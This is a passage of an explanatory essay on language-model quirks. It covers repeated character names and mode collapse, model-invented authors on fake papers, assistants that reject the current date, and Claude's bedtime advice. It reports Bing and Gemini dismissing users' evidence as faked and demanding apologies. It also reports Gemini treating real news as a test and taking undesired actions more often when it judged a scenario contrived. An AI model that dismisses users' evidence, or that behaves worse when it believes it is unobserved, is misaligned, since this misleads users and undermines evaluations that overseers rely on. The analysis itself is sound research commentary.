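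Brzozowski and Chung describe the pairings as far above chance, but their figures for Claude support a weaker claim. In Sonnet 4's 30 answers about pairs, Elena Vasquez appeared in 18 and Marcus Chen in 9. They appeared together in 7, compared with an average of 5.4 if the model had chosen the names independently. Across all nine Claude versions, they appeared together 26 times, compared with about 13 if each version had chosen them independently. Claude does seem to favor the pairing, but the popularity of each name alone would account for about half of their joint appearances.

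The favourite names also change from one version to the next. Elena Rodriguez was an earlier default of Claude's. A later default, Elena Vasquez, fell from 66% in Sonnet 4 to 6% in Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that someone actively suppresses these names when a new model comes out. Their only evidence is the drop between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, which is much too large to be chance but could also have come from a change in the training data. In the Opus line, the successive rates were 30%, 16%, 30%, 23% and 10%. With 30 prompts per version, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the first and last rates about one time in ten.

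A low rate doesn't prove that a model has stopped using a name, either. Brzozowski and Chung mention a blog post by Jochen Voss, who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the name of a software developer 100 times and got Marcus Chen every time. In their own single-expert prompts, which are mostly about scientists, the same model never used that name. A default name can evidently be specific to one occupation, so a test has to cover many occupations before anyone can conclude that the name is gone.

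### What OLMo's training data contain

Outsiders can look for the source of OLMo 3's lighthouse stories because the Allen Institute publishes the model's training data. Hamilton and Mimno trained a classifier to pick out fiction and found 78,958 stories in the post-training data. Only 3,053 of them (just under 4%) contained any of the 11 words.

The rates per million words show where each word became more common:

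| Word | Pretraining fiction | Post-training stories | OLMo 3's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| mayor | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 |
| keeper | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

Elara was already 90 times as common in the post-training stories as in the pretraining fiction, so it isn't surprising that OLMo uses the name so often. Lighthouses are harder to explain, because they were only about twice as common in the post-training stories. Yet OLMo's own stories mention them almost 200 times as often as the post-training stories do.

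Of the 3,053 matching stories, 2,092 were examples for supervised fine-tuning, 548 came from the preference data and 370 came from the reinforcement learning data. The paper doesn't account for the other 43. At least half of the matching stories came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and from datasets derived from it. The words were more common in some smaller collections. They appeared in 20.4% of the 1,650 stories in IF_multi_constraints, compared with about 3% of the WildChat stories.

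Hamilton and Mimno emphasize preference data in their abstract, where 8.0% of the stories matched, compared with 3.0% in the fine-tuning examples. But they counted only the accepted answer in each preference pair. Preference training would favour lighthouses only if the rejected stories had fewer of them. The data are public, so anyone could count the lighthouses in the rejected stories.

So small a minority may also dominate the output for a simple reason. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese series, video games and American cartoons, where the request largely dictates the characters. In the experiment, the models received no such guidance. If lighthouse stories are common among the few training examples that answer a bare "write a story", OLMo may just be imitating those examples. Hamilton and Mimno don't report how common they are in that group, so we can't infer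 much from the 4% about what to expect from OLMo when the prompt leaves the choice open.

They offer a different explanation, but only as speculation for later work to test. The post-training stories include adult content and copyrighted characters, which OLMo rarely writes, so training may have steered it towards the safest stories in the collection. Gizmodo also presented this as a possibility. It could explain why fan fiction disappears from the output, but not why OLMo writes about lighthouses rather than farms or schools, which are just as safe. Giving OLMo the same five prompts after each stage of its training would at least show at which stage the lighthouses start to appear.

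### A taste for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces mode collapse to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, they will slightly prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers, which the paper calls typicality bias.

To work out the effect, suppose that the reward for an answer has two parts:

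reward = u + α × ln(p)

Here u is how good the answer really is, p is the probability the model gave the answer before this training, and α is the strength of the bias. An answer with a higher p is more typical, so a positive α raises its reward.

At the optimum, reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward ÷ β), as in the goblin case, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With the two-part reward, the factor becomes exp(u ÷ β) × exp(α × ln(p) ÷ β). The last term is the same as p raised to the power α ÷ β. Multiplying it by the old probability p gives:

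new probability ∝ p^γ × exp(u ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". If all the answers are equally good, exp(u ÷ β) is the same for each of them and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Training then only raises each probability to the power γ. With no bias, γ is 1 and nothing changes. Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from the other answers to the most likely ones.

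Suppose a model chooses among 99 names, one with a probability of 2% and 98 with 1% each. With γ = 3, the most likely name has a weight of 2³ = 8 and the others have a weight of 1 each, so its probability rises to 8 ÷ (8 + 98), or 7.5%. With γ = 6, its weight is 2⁶ = 64 and its probability rises to 64 ÷ (64 + 98), or 39.5%.

To measure the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They estimated α as 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer's odds of being rated more helpful rose by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47 if it was more typical than the other answer by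 one standard deviation of the within-pair differences.

This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but familiarity may not be the reason. Typical text may also be clearer or better organised than other text that is equally correct, so some of the measured bias could be a preference for good writing.

A bigger problem is that the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer, but the researchers measured typicality as the average log-probability per token. The two are equal for a one-token answer. In that case, the measured α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the plausible value used earlier for Llama, give γ = 6.7, which would mean a severe collapse. But in an 800-token story, one unusual name hardly changes the average, so α has to be divided by 800. That gives γ = 1.007, which would barely affect the choice of name.

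Raters may well notice a familiar name however long the story is, but we can't tell from the HelpSteer data how much it sways them. A direct test, not yet run, would show raters the same story twice with only the keeper's name changed. The formula explains how a small bias could make a favourite name dominant, but the measured α doesn't show that this happened.

Training does not always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce text that is too varied compared with the text it should resemble, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. However, it also notes that preference training reduced diversity in earlier studies.

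### Can a rare name become the favourite?

Raising probabilities to a power γ above 1 widens the gaps between them but keeps their order. If one name starts out ten times rarer than another, it will be a thousand times rarer at γ = 3. The name Elara almost never appears in novels or in OLMo's pretraining fiction, so a bias towards familiar text should have made it even rarer. That bias can't explain the name's rise from pretraining alone.

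One possible answer is that a name can be rare overall but likely in a particular context. Few people are called Elias, but after the words "the old lighthouse keeper was called", Elias may be more likely than John or Michael. The relevant p is the name's probability at that point in the story, which you can't get from a word count over millions of documents.

Fine-tuning may also have changed the ranking before the preference training began. Nearly the same γ fits all three of OLMo's names surprisingly well. Elara was 2.05 times as common as Elias in the post-training stories and 7.4 times as common in OLMo's own stories, which implies a γ of 2.8, since 2.05 to the power 2.8 is about 7.4. Elias was 2.43 times as common as Mara in the training stories and 10.5 times as common in the output, which implies a γ of 2.7.

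With only three names, this could easily be a coincidence, especially as Hamilton and Mimno chose them because they were common in the output. The occupations don't fit the pattern, since "mayor" was nearly three times as common as "keeper" in the training stories, but OLMo used "keeper" 2.6 times as often. The keepers presumably came with the lighthouses, but the formula doesn't explain why lighthouses became more common.

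This doesn't explain how Elara entered the post-training stories. Some of those stories came from ChatGPT, so OLMo may have learned the name from another model's output. There are only guesses about where the first model to use such a name got it. Brzozowski and Chung describe a newsletter in which Max Read suggests that Elara Voss combines Lilian Voss from *World of Warcraft* with Elara Dorne from *Star Wars: The Old Republic*. They also cite Guillaume Laforge, who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions in a collection of science fiction. Nobody has shown that either source affected a model.

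### Favourite numbers

Asking for a random number should be a cleaner test of mode collapse than asking for a name, because the right distribution is obvious. A fair choice from 1 to 100 gives each number a 1% probability. The chance that some number comes up seven or more times in 100 separate conversations is then below 1%, so a model's favourite is easy to detect.

Typicality bias can't create a favourite number unless the pretrained model already gives some numbers higher probabilities than others. If all 100 numbers start at 1%, raising each probability to the same power and rescaling leaves them all at 1%. The pretrained probabilities are probably uneven, though, since people write some numbers more often than others. The problem with averaging over tokens also nearly disappears because a number is such a short answer. If one number starts at 2% and 98 others start at 1% each, the first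 would make up just over half of all answers at γ = 6.7.

Peter West and Christopher Potts compared pretrained ("base") and post-trained ("aligned") models in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025). *Verbalized Sampling* cites their work as evidence that post-training reduces diversity. The formula predicts a change in that direction, but other kinds of training could also narrow a model's choices. More specifically, the formula predicts that a model's favourite number will stay the same during preference training. If the favourite changed from 7 to 42 during that stage, sharpening alone couldn't be the reason.

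### Forbidding the favourites

To reduce repetition, Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model a list of its own 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. The chance that two characters had the same name fell from 7.3% to 1.6%.

After the ban, new favourites replaced the old ones. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had often used Tiber, now called 44 characters Hemlock. Qwen 3.6 35B switched from Elara to Zog, and Ministral 3 14B from Elias to Veyra. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a balloon effect. They write that the new names concentrate just as heavily, but that overstates their result. The new favourites contributed only about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of a shared name, compared with about 7 for the old ones before the ban.

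The ban also made the names less natural. Official name registers contained 52% of the first names in the English stories before the ban, and only 20% afterwards. In German the share fell from 43% to 9%. If the ban had only removed the top 20, the next most popular names would have moved up, and many of those would have been real. The long list of forbidden names seems to have led the models to invent names.

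Llama 3.3 70B got worse when given the list. It had rarely named its characters before, but with the list it called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine in about 200 stories. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help either. Repetition rose slightly on average, although that could be due to chance.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several options at once, which worked much better. A collapsed model asked for one joke gives its most likely one, but when it is asked for five jokes with a probability for each, the most likely reply is a varied list. According to the paper, this makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request does. The model must still be able to produce the other answers, so post-training has changed its behaviour more than its capability.

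The probabilities may matter little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares this method with a plain request for a list of answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o gave 92.8% of the valid ones in response to the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. Stating probabilities raised a small Llama model's coverage by about one percentage point. When the instruction was in the system prompt, stating probabilities helped both models, but GPT-4o gained only about one point.

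Mozo Quesada and colleagues adapted the idea to names. The model first writes a story with placeholders for the characters, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities, and a program picks one. This alone reduced the chance of a shared name by 89%. Adding a counter that rejects any name that has become too frequent brought the reduction to 95%, leaving a 0.4% chance of a shared name. The method uses more than three times as many tokens per story.

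However, changing the characters' names doesn't make the plots more varied. In a side experiment without the five required objects, the stories became more alike whatever the characters were called. Three readers compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which method was used for each, and showed no clear preference for the new method's names over the usual ones. Someone who reads only one story can't tell that its hero's name appears in thousands of others.

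### From chatbots to books and journals

The repetition becomes visible when many people publish what the models write. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that Elias Thorne appears in self-published books, on YouTube and on fake news sites. The software engineer Daniel May noticed that Google searches for the name were rare until late 2025 and spiked in early 2026.

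Brzozowski and Chung looked for the names their tests had turned up. A volcano website that predates chatbots now lists Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen as its expert team. A Canadian clinic's site lists Elena Vasquez among its therapists, with a portrait that Brzozowski and Chung traced to a library of free stock photographs. One pen name on Amazon has 88 books, with the same pair as recurring heroes. Real people also have these names, so the evidence in each case is that nobody with that name seems to work in the stated field at the stated institution.

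The names have also reached academic databases. On ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers, Brzozowski and Chung found 436 records that list such names as authors. One paper lists both Aris Thorne and Elena Vasquez, each a name that a different company's models produce especially often. They also counted pages containing pairs of the invented experts' surnames, which surged in December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026. Pages containing ordinary surnames, counted for comparison, stayed at 2 to 11 a month from 2024 to 2026.

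The largest find was 1,655 records on Zenodo attributed to two journals that don't exist. Zenodo is a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, and it gives uploads a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals use for papers. The uploaders dated the papers between 2020 and 2023, but the registration service's timestamps show that 99% were registered in March and April 2026.

Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. Brzozowski and Chung stress that they collected these records without searching for her name. But they had taken the two journal titles from records they found through names like hers, so her first place is weaker evidence than it looks. Liam Chen, who came second with 74 papers, wasn't a favourite name of any model they tested. As of May 2026, the search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of these papers, but any service that collects DOI records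 automatically could pick them up.

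## Refusing to accept the date

Several AI assistants have gotten the current year wrong and then defended their answer, sometimes by accusing the user of faking evidence. Training explains the wrong year fairly well, but the accusations are harder to explain.

### From Bing to Gemini 3

In February 2023 someone asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot what time *Avatar: The Way of Water* was playing in Blackpool. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes screenshots in which the chatbot answered that the film wasn't out yet. It wrote that the release date was 16 December 2022 and that today was 12 February 2023, "which is before December 16, 2022". It then said it was very confident that the year was 2022. When the user replied that their phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone was malfunctioning, and later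 told the user to apologise or end the conversation.

Business Today (2023) warned that the screenshots could be fake, but also mentioned a Reddit user who asked Bing the same question and was told they had time-travelled. According to The Decoder, Bing gave the correct date when asked directly, so it didn't simply lack the date. Microsoft told Pringle that it expected mistakes during the preview, but it did not explain this one.

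In spring 2025, people reported similar trouble with Gemini 2.5 on Google's developer forum. In *Time craziness from the past*, a user describes telling the model that it was 29 March 2025. The model kept saying it was May 2024 and called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical". In another thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a script's output contained dates from 2025, which Gemini blamed on a faulty clock on the user's computer. When the user questioned this, Gemini apologised only for calling the dates "far" in the future, since April 2025 was "only about a year from now".

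Some replies in that thread blame the missing tools in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, which they say provides none unless the user switches them on, while Gemini's own website gives the model search and other tools. But a missing tool can't fully explain the problem. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, the model gives the date as 3 April 2025 and then objects that the user's document treats the Southern California fires of January 2025 as a past event. Its list of future dates also includes 1 April, two days before the date it gave.

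The programmer Simon Willison asked another Google model, the image model Nano Banana, about events in December 2024. It replied that the date was in the future, even though Google gave its training cutoff as June 2025. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) cites Willison's September 2025 post about the exchange.

The best-known case came two months later. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025 and described the result on X. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), the model insisted that it was still 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, but it called them fabricated and listed supposed signs that an AI had made them. He then realised he had forgotten to switch on the search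 tool. When he turned it on, the model looked up the headlines, accepted the year and apologised.

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, made the news for a different mistake. Asked whether 2027 was next year, they answered no. Mint's *Google's AI overview says 2026 is next year. Elon Musk reacts* (2026) quotes a version that gave the current year as 2025. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) quotes one that had the current year right but still called 2028 next year. Futurism also got an opening "No" from ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both corrected themselves within the same answer. Claude had also stated the full date correctly. Gemini 3 answered correctly. Most of the wrong answers were errors in counting from a known year, so only the version that gave the year as 2025 belongs with the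 earlier cases.

Gemini 3 Pro still showed this habit in several reasoning traces, the text the model writes before it answers, that a user posted in February 2026. The model had access to search and nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but in its reasoning it treated news from 2026 as satire, a simulation or a test. The disbelief now appeared mostly in the reasoning rather than in the answers. These are single conversations, so they don't show how common the habit was or whether models released since then have it.

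### Why models misjudge the year

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so it has no direct way to know the current date unless the prompt or a tool supplies it. Developers often put the date in the system prompt. Without it, the model can only go by its training data. Those documents were all written before the training cutoff, so "today" and "this year" in them refer to dates that have passed by the time anyone uses the model.

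*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) lists a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024 with a stated training cutoff of October 2023, 10 months earlier. If people use such a model evenly for 12 months after its release, it is on average 10 + 6 = 16 months past its cutoff. A model that assumes the current date is its cutoff date would be wrong about the year throughout those 12 months. It would do much better by adding 16 months, but it wouldn't learn to do that from ordinary text.

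Developers have been shortening the time between a model's training cutoff and its release, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4 came out four months after its stated cutoff, so if it were used evenly for a year after release, the average use would come 10 months after the cutoff.

Models also tend to underestimate how recent their training data are, because people keep writing about events for years. Suppose that people write 100 pages about a month's events during that month and 20 more in each later month. A month that ended two years before the cutoff then has 100 + 24 × 20 = 580 pages in the training data, while the last month has only 100. Because the final months have so few pages, a model can mistake an earlier month for the end of its data.

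Real data show the same imbalance. The pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, run to December 2023. When van Adrichem and colleagues searched them for the phrase "In [year]", the most frequent year was 2008 in the main collection and 2010 in the smaller one that followed it. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) had already found that a model's knowledge of a given source often matches a date far from the reported cutoff, partly because new web crawls still collect many old pages.

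Thin coverage could explain the Nano Banana case, where the date lay six months before the cutoff. It also fits the year Gemini 2.5 gave. Google puts the cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Flash at January 2025, but Pęzik and colleagues found that its knowledge of news events fell sharply in March and June 2024. Forum users kept getting April or May 2024 as the current date, much closer to those drops than to the official cutoff. Some of them were using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the match is only suggestive.

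### A stated year and an implied one

Bing and Gemini 2.5 both stated the right date and still treated the previous month as the future, which is harder to explain. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured what a model treats as the present in two ways, and their work offers a possible explanation.

The first uses grammar. It compares how likely a model is to continue "In 1960 there", "In 1961 there" and so on with "was" or "were" rather than "is", "are" or "will". The first year in which the present and future forms are more likely is the current year implied by the model's grammar. In 13 pretrained models, that year was on average about 10 months from the training cutoff. It was too early in eight, right in four and too late in one.

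The second measure is the year that a model states when asked. Before any assistant training, OLMo 2's answer varied with the wording of the prompt. The small version's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across wordings. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time. The researchers then retrained the small model on altered examples. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, it answered 2223. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, it answered 2021. The best-tested part of the explanation is therefore that fine-tuning made the answer consistent and the years in the examples determined what it was.

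Supplying the date had very different effects on the year the model stated and the year its grammar implied. The researchers fine-tuned a version of the small model with the current year in its system prompt, then tested it with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the given year in 94.6% of cases, but its grammar implied that year in only 1.7%. A model like this can repeat the date from its prompt and, in the next sentence, write about a recent event as if it hadn't happened yet.

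Larger models did somewhat better. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B always stated the given year, and its grammar matched that year in 53% of cases. Google's Gemma 3 27B was an exception, stating the given year only 29.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the 12B version. Many of the years were absurd as current dates, so a low score may partly reflect a sensible refusal to accept them.

The tests did not include Bing's model or Gemini, and choosing "was" after "In 2025 there" is simpler than judging whether a fire has happened yet. The result shows that one kind of error can occur without the other, as the screenshots and forum posts suggest.

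### How well models know their own cutoff

A model could correct for the gap if it knew when its training data ended. Pęzik and colleagues tested 35 models on this. They collected 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered reliably beforehand. They had another model score the answers from 0 to 2 and looked for dates at which the scores dropped. They also asked each model for its cutoff.

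| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
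| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Developers had stated a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. The model's own answer was earlier than that date in 17 cases, the same in six and never later. Random errors would have fallen on both sides. Thin coverage of the last months probably explains some of the early answers, but not the one from gpt-oss-120b, which was about two years earlier than its measured drop. Its answer, September 2021, was the cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the model may have learned the date from text by or about older chatbots, though nobody has traced the source.

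Many models show two drops. In 11 models from nine companies, the first falls on 19 or 26 February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drop may mark the end of a first phase of training, after which the developer added less data, but nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase in the same fortnight. It seems more likely that the questions changed, or that a source of text used by all nine companies did. The final drops differ from model to model and are better evidence of each one's cutoff.

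Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked about single facts instead. Their questions covered US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026, and most had four possible answers. Models chose an answer and also chose whether to claim they knew it. The accuracy scores excluded any figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 chose correctly 76% of the time but claimed to know only 38% of the facts.

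Caution may explain some of that difference, since someone who is fairly sure of a share price to the cent might still say they don't know it, but the difference is too large for caution to explain all of it. For the period that GPT-5's knowledge covers, it was right about 75% of the facts it claimed not to know. For later dates, where it had to guess, the figure was 33%. If guesses about the earlier facts were also right 33% of the time, GPT-5 must have known about 63% of the ones it claimed not to know.

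GPT-5's claims to know things were unreliable for single facts but accurately marked where its knowledge ended. They stopped in the third quarter of 2024, the quarter in which its accuracy collapsed and OpenAI places its cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B did worse, claiming knowledge until early 2023 even though its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021.

Llama's final drop came in September 2023 on the news questions, more than two years later than on the financial ones. An exact monthly figure appears in far fewer documents than a major news story, so a model can answer questions about a year's major news but almost none about its statistics. It therefore makes little sense to speak of a single knowledge cutoff for a model.

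### Why evidence fails to persuade

A wrong starting belief about the date would do little harm if a screenshot could correct it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why one screenshot might not be enough, even for a perfect reasoner.

Suppose a model gives only a 5% probability to the year being 2025. The user then shows it a news article that is five times as likely to turn up if the year is 2025 as if someone is faking the date. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by five, from 1:19 to 5:19, which raises the probability to 21%. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength raises the odds to 25:19, a probability of 57%, and a third raises the probability to 87%.

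Karpathy's articles, images and screenshots all reached the model through him, so they were not independent evidence. A person who would fake one would probably fake the rest, so the second and third add little, and the probability that the year is really 2025 could stay near 21%. Search results don't come through Karpathy. If they are 100 times as likely in a real 2025 as in a faked one, they raise that probability from 5% to 84% on their own. That would explain why Gemini 3 accepted the date as soon as it could search.

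The error comes mostly from the low starting probability. A model that allowed for the time between its training and its use might start at 50%, and the first article would then raise that to 83%.

Nobody has shown that models revise probabilities in this way, and one of Gemini 2.5's reasoning traces suggests that it didn't even consider the correct date possible. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model was told that it was 3 April 2025 and listed possible reasons for the user's statement: a typing error, which it rated most likely, a sincere belief that it was 2025, a test of the model, or a computer with the wrong date. It didn't list the possibility that the user was right. That omission amounts to a probability of zero, which no evidence could raise.

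The conversation itself may add to the resistance. A model generates each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. It has learned from human writing, in which people who have just said they are very confident seldom reverse themselves in the next line. Bing's tone hardened with every reply. If its earlier replies were the cause, the same evidence should be more likely to change its answer at the start of a new conversation, which would be easy to check.

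### The present as fiction or a test

Gemini 3 Pro's traces from February 2026 are stranger because the model had the evidence it needed to accept the date. Its prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and its search tool returned current news. In one trace, the model took that date as further evidence that someone was testing it. By Bayes' rule, a date in the prompt changes the odds very little, because it is about as likely to appear in a staged scenario as in a real one, and a model that takes staging seriously can explain away almost anything else it reads in the same way.

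People who have seen such traces suggest several causes, including reinforcement learning on artificial scenarios. Developers train models on large numbers of invented tasks, with made-up companies, documents and dates, so a model might learn that the situations it meets are usually staged. In its reasoning during safety tests, Gemini also often describes contrived settings as puzzles or simulations. Google could test this explanation by showing the same real news to successive versions of the model from one training run and checking whether the model calls it simulated more often as training progresses.

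Another suggestion is that Gemini learned distrust from training against deceptive inputs, such as web pages with hidden instructions meant to hijack an assistant. If so, it should be wary of any surprising claim on a web page, including claims about events long before its cutoff. The traces posted so far concern recent events, but this is only slight evidence against the idea, because people looking for problems with dates were unlikely to find anything else.

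A third possible cause is training text about AI tests. The web now contains many accounts of researchers putting models into fictional situations, and a model trained on them may assume that an odd situation is also fictional. This could explain why Gemini mentions tests in its reasoning traces, while Bing in 2023 blamed the user's phone. Retraining the model without this text would settle the question but would be very expensive. A cheaper experiment would be to add such text to the training data of a small open model.

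No one has tested these suggestions directly on dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments show where a model's stated year comes from, but not why the model would call the real year fictional.

The suspicion may not need a special cause. Someone certain that it was 2024 would also suspect a hoax if they received a newspaper from 2026. Dates in prompts are also sometimes false. Qian and colleagues, for example, told models to assume a past date and predict figures that they might already know. GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. It answered as if the date were true while still using what it knew. A model that has learned to treat a date as part of a role can easily treat a true date the same way.

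The habit uses extra time and tokens, and it could affect how a model behaves. In some safety tests, Gemini was more likely to take an undesired action when it reasoned that the scenario was contrived, apparently because it thought its actions had no real consequences. A model that mistakes ordinary news for a simulation might make the same error in real work, though nobody has linked the reasoning traces about the date to any such action.

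A simple experiment could show whether a model rejects the date because it assumes the wrong year or because it generally suspects that what it sees is staged. The model would answer the same questions about current news with no date, with only a date, and with a date plus a sentence explaining that its training ended many months ago and that the world will have changed. If it stops mentioning simulations in the last condition, it was mainly failing to allow for the time since its training ended. If it still mentions them, something in its training has made it doubt whatever it reads.

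## Bedtime advice, spiritual talk and self-reproach

A model without a clock can misjudge the time of day as well as the year. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that it kept telling them to go to bed, sometimes in the middle of the morning. The advice resembles an anxious parent's fussing, so it looks more like a personality trait than a mistake about the time. Other habits also look like personality, including a fondness for certain philosophers, a tendency to drift into mystical talk, and episodes of self-condemnation.

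### Bedtime at half past eight in the morning

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of people on Reddit complaining that Claude told them to go to sleep, with some complaints months old. In one reply, Claude told a user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another user wrote that at about 8:30 in the morning, Claude often told them to get some rest and continue in the morning. IBM (2026) noted in its newsletter that the advice could interrupt debugging or business planning, and that Claude sometimes told users to "call it a day" or "go garden".

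Sam McAllister of Anthropic wrote on X that the habit was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. He found the reminders useful when they were right but sometimes too "coddling". dpa-AFX (2026) took his post to mean that Anthropic had not added the reminders intentionally. His post confirms that the habit exists, but nobody has published a count or shown what triggers it.

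Some users attributed the advice to Anthropic's concern for their wellbeing. IBM quotes Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have. It says Claude "should pay attention to user wellbeing" and avoid fostering excessive engagement or reliance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says post-training aims to produce an assistant that behaves according to those values. The bedtime advice may be one of those values taken too far, as one would expect of a quirk from character training. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers this explanation unlikely because Claude receives no information about a person's usage. That is a good objection to the idea of a deliberate feature that tracks hours of use, but a trained habit wouldn't need such data because it could respond to the length of the current conversation.

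Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude was reflecting the many books in its training data about people's need for sleep. The phrases surely come from human writing, but something in Anthropic's own training probably made them more likely. Other companies' models were trained on much the same books, and none of these reports mentions one of those models telling users to go to bed.

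Leo Derikiants, co-founder of the research company Mind Simulation Lab, suggested that Claude uses phrases like "good night" when its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is nearly full. A Reddit user quoted by IBM similarly suggested that the model is too polite to admit that an overlong chat will lead to mistakes, but neither offered measurements.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a limited set of partners in April 2026, reports that the model tended to wind down conversations earlier than users expected, even when it seemed engaged in the topic. If other Claude models share this tendency, "get some rest" may just be their usual way to end a conversation that reads like a late working session, even when the context window is far from full. This is only weak evidence, because the complaints were mostly about other Claude models.

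The most cynical theory is that Claude tells users to go to bed because Anthropic wants to save computing power. The company had several outages in 2026, and in May it signed a deal with SpaceX for more capacity, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic's Claude is telling users to 'go to bed'* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez counts the deal as evidence against the theory, but it is weak evidence because Reddit users were already discussing the habit in February. A better objection is that bedtime advice would be a poor way to save computing power. Anthropic already limits how much subscribers can use Claude, many business customers pay by the token, and a user who argues about bedtime uses more computing power than one who gets an answer.

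Derikiants also mentioned a hidden system prompt as a possible cause. McAllister's promise of a fix "in future models" suggests that the habit is in the weights, because Anthropic could delete a line from a prompt the same day. Anthropic does repair some problems that way. In June 2026, it largely fixed weaknesses in Fable 5's answers about suicide and self-harm by changing the system prompt on its website.

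Users had suggested that Claude went by the time at which a chat began, and the wrong hours of its bedtime reminders are consistent with this. McAllister replied that the reminders often come during the day, when they are wrong, and IBM inferred that they don't depend on a timestamp. That doesn't follow, because a chat begun at 11 p.m. and resumed at 8:30 the next morning would produce this mistake if the model had only the starting time. This would also explain why Claude told someone at breakfast to pick things up again in the morning. Alternatively, the model may have no information about the time and be right only by luck. For someone who uses it evenly over a sixteen-hour day, of which the last three hours count as late, the reminders would then be right 3 times out of 16, or 19%.

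An experimenter could distinguish between most of these explanations by running a few thousand simulated chats, varying the stated time, the conversation length and the system prompt one at a time, and counting the bedtime remarks. If the remarks became more common in longer conversations regardless of the stated time, the closing habit would be the better explanation. If they appeared only with Anthropic's system prompt, the prompt would better explain them.

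### One trait brings a whole speaker

In February, a Reddit user compared Claude's talk of bedtime to what their parents said when the user was irritable as a child. Under one theory of language models, that comparison is close to a literal explanation. In *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish discuss a version of this theory from "The Void", an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist. Nostalgebraist argues that an assistant is a language model trained to play a character that its developers never fully defined, so patterns from human writing fill the gaps.

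The persona account builds on this, starting with pretraining. A model predicts the next word better if it picks up signs of who is writing, so it learns which habits go together. For example, someone who asks whether you have eaten is more likely than average to tell you to go to bed. Post-training then rewards one of those habits. It can make that habit more common by making the kind of speaker who has it more likely, which makes the speaker's other habits more common too.

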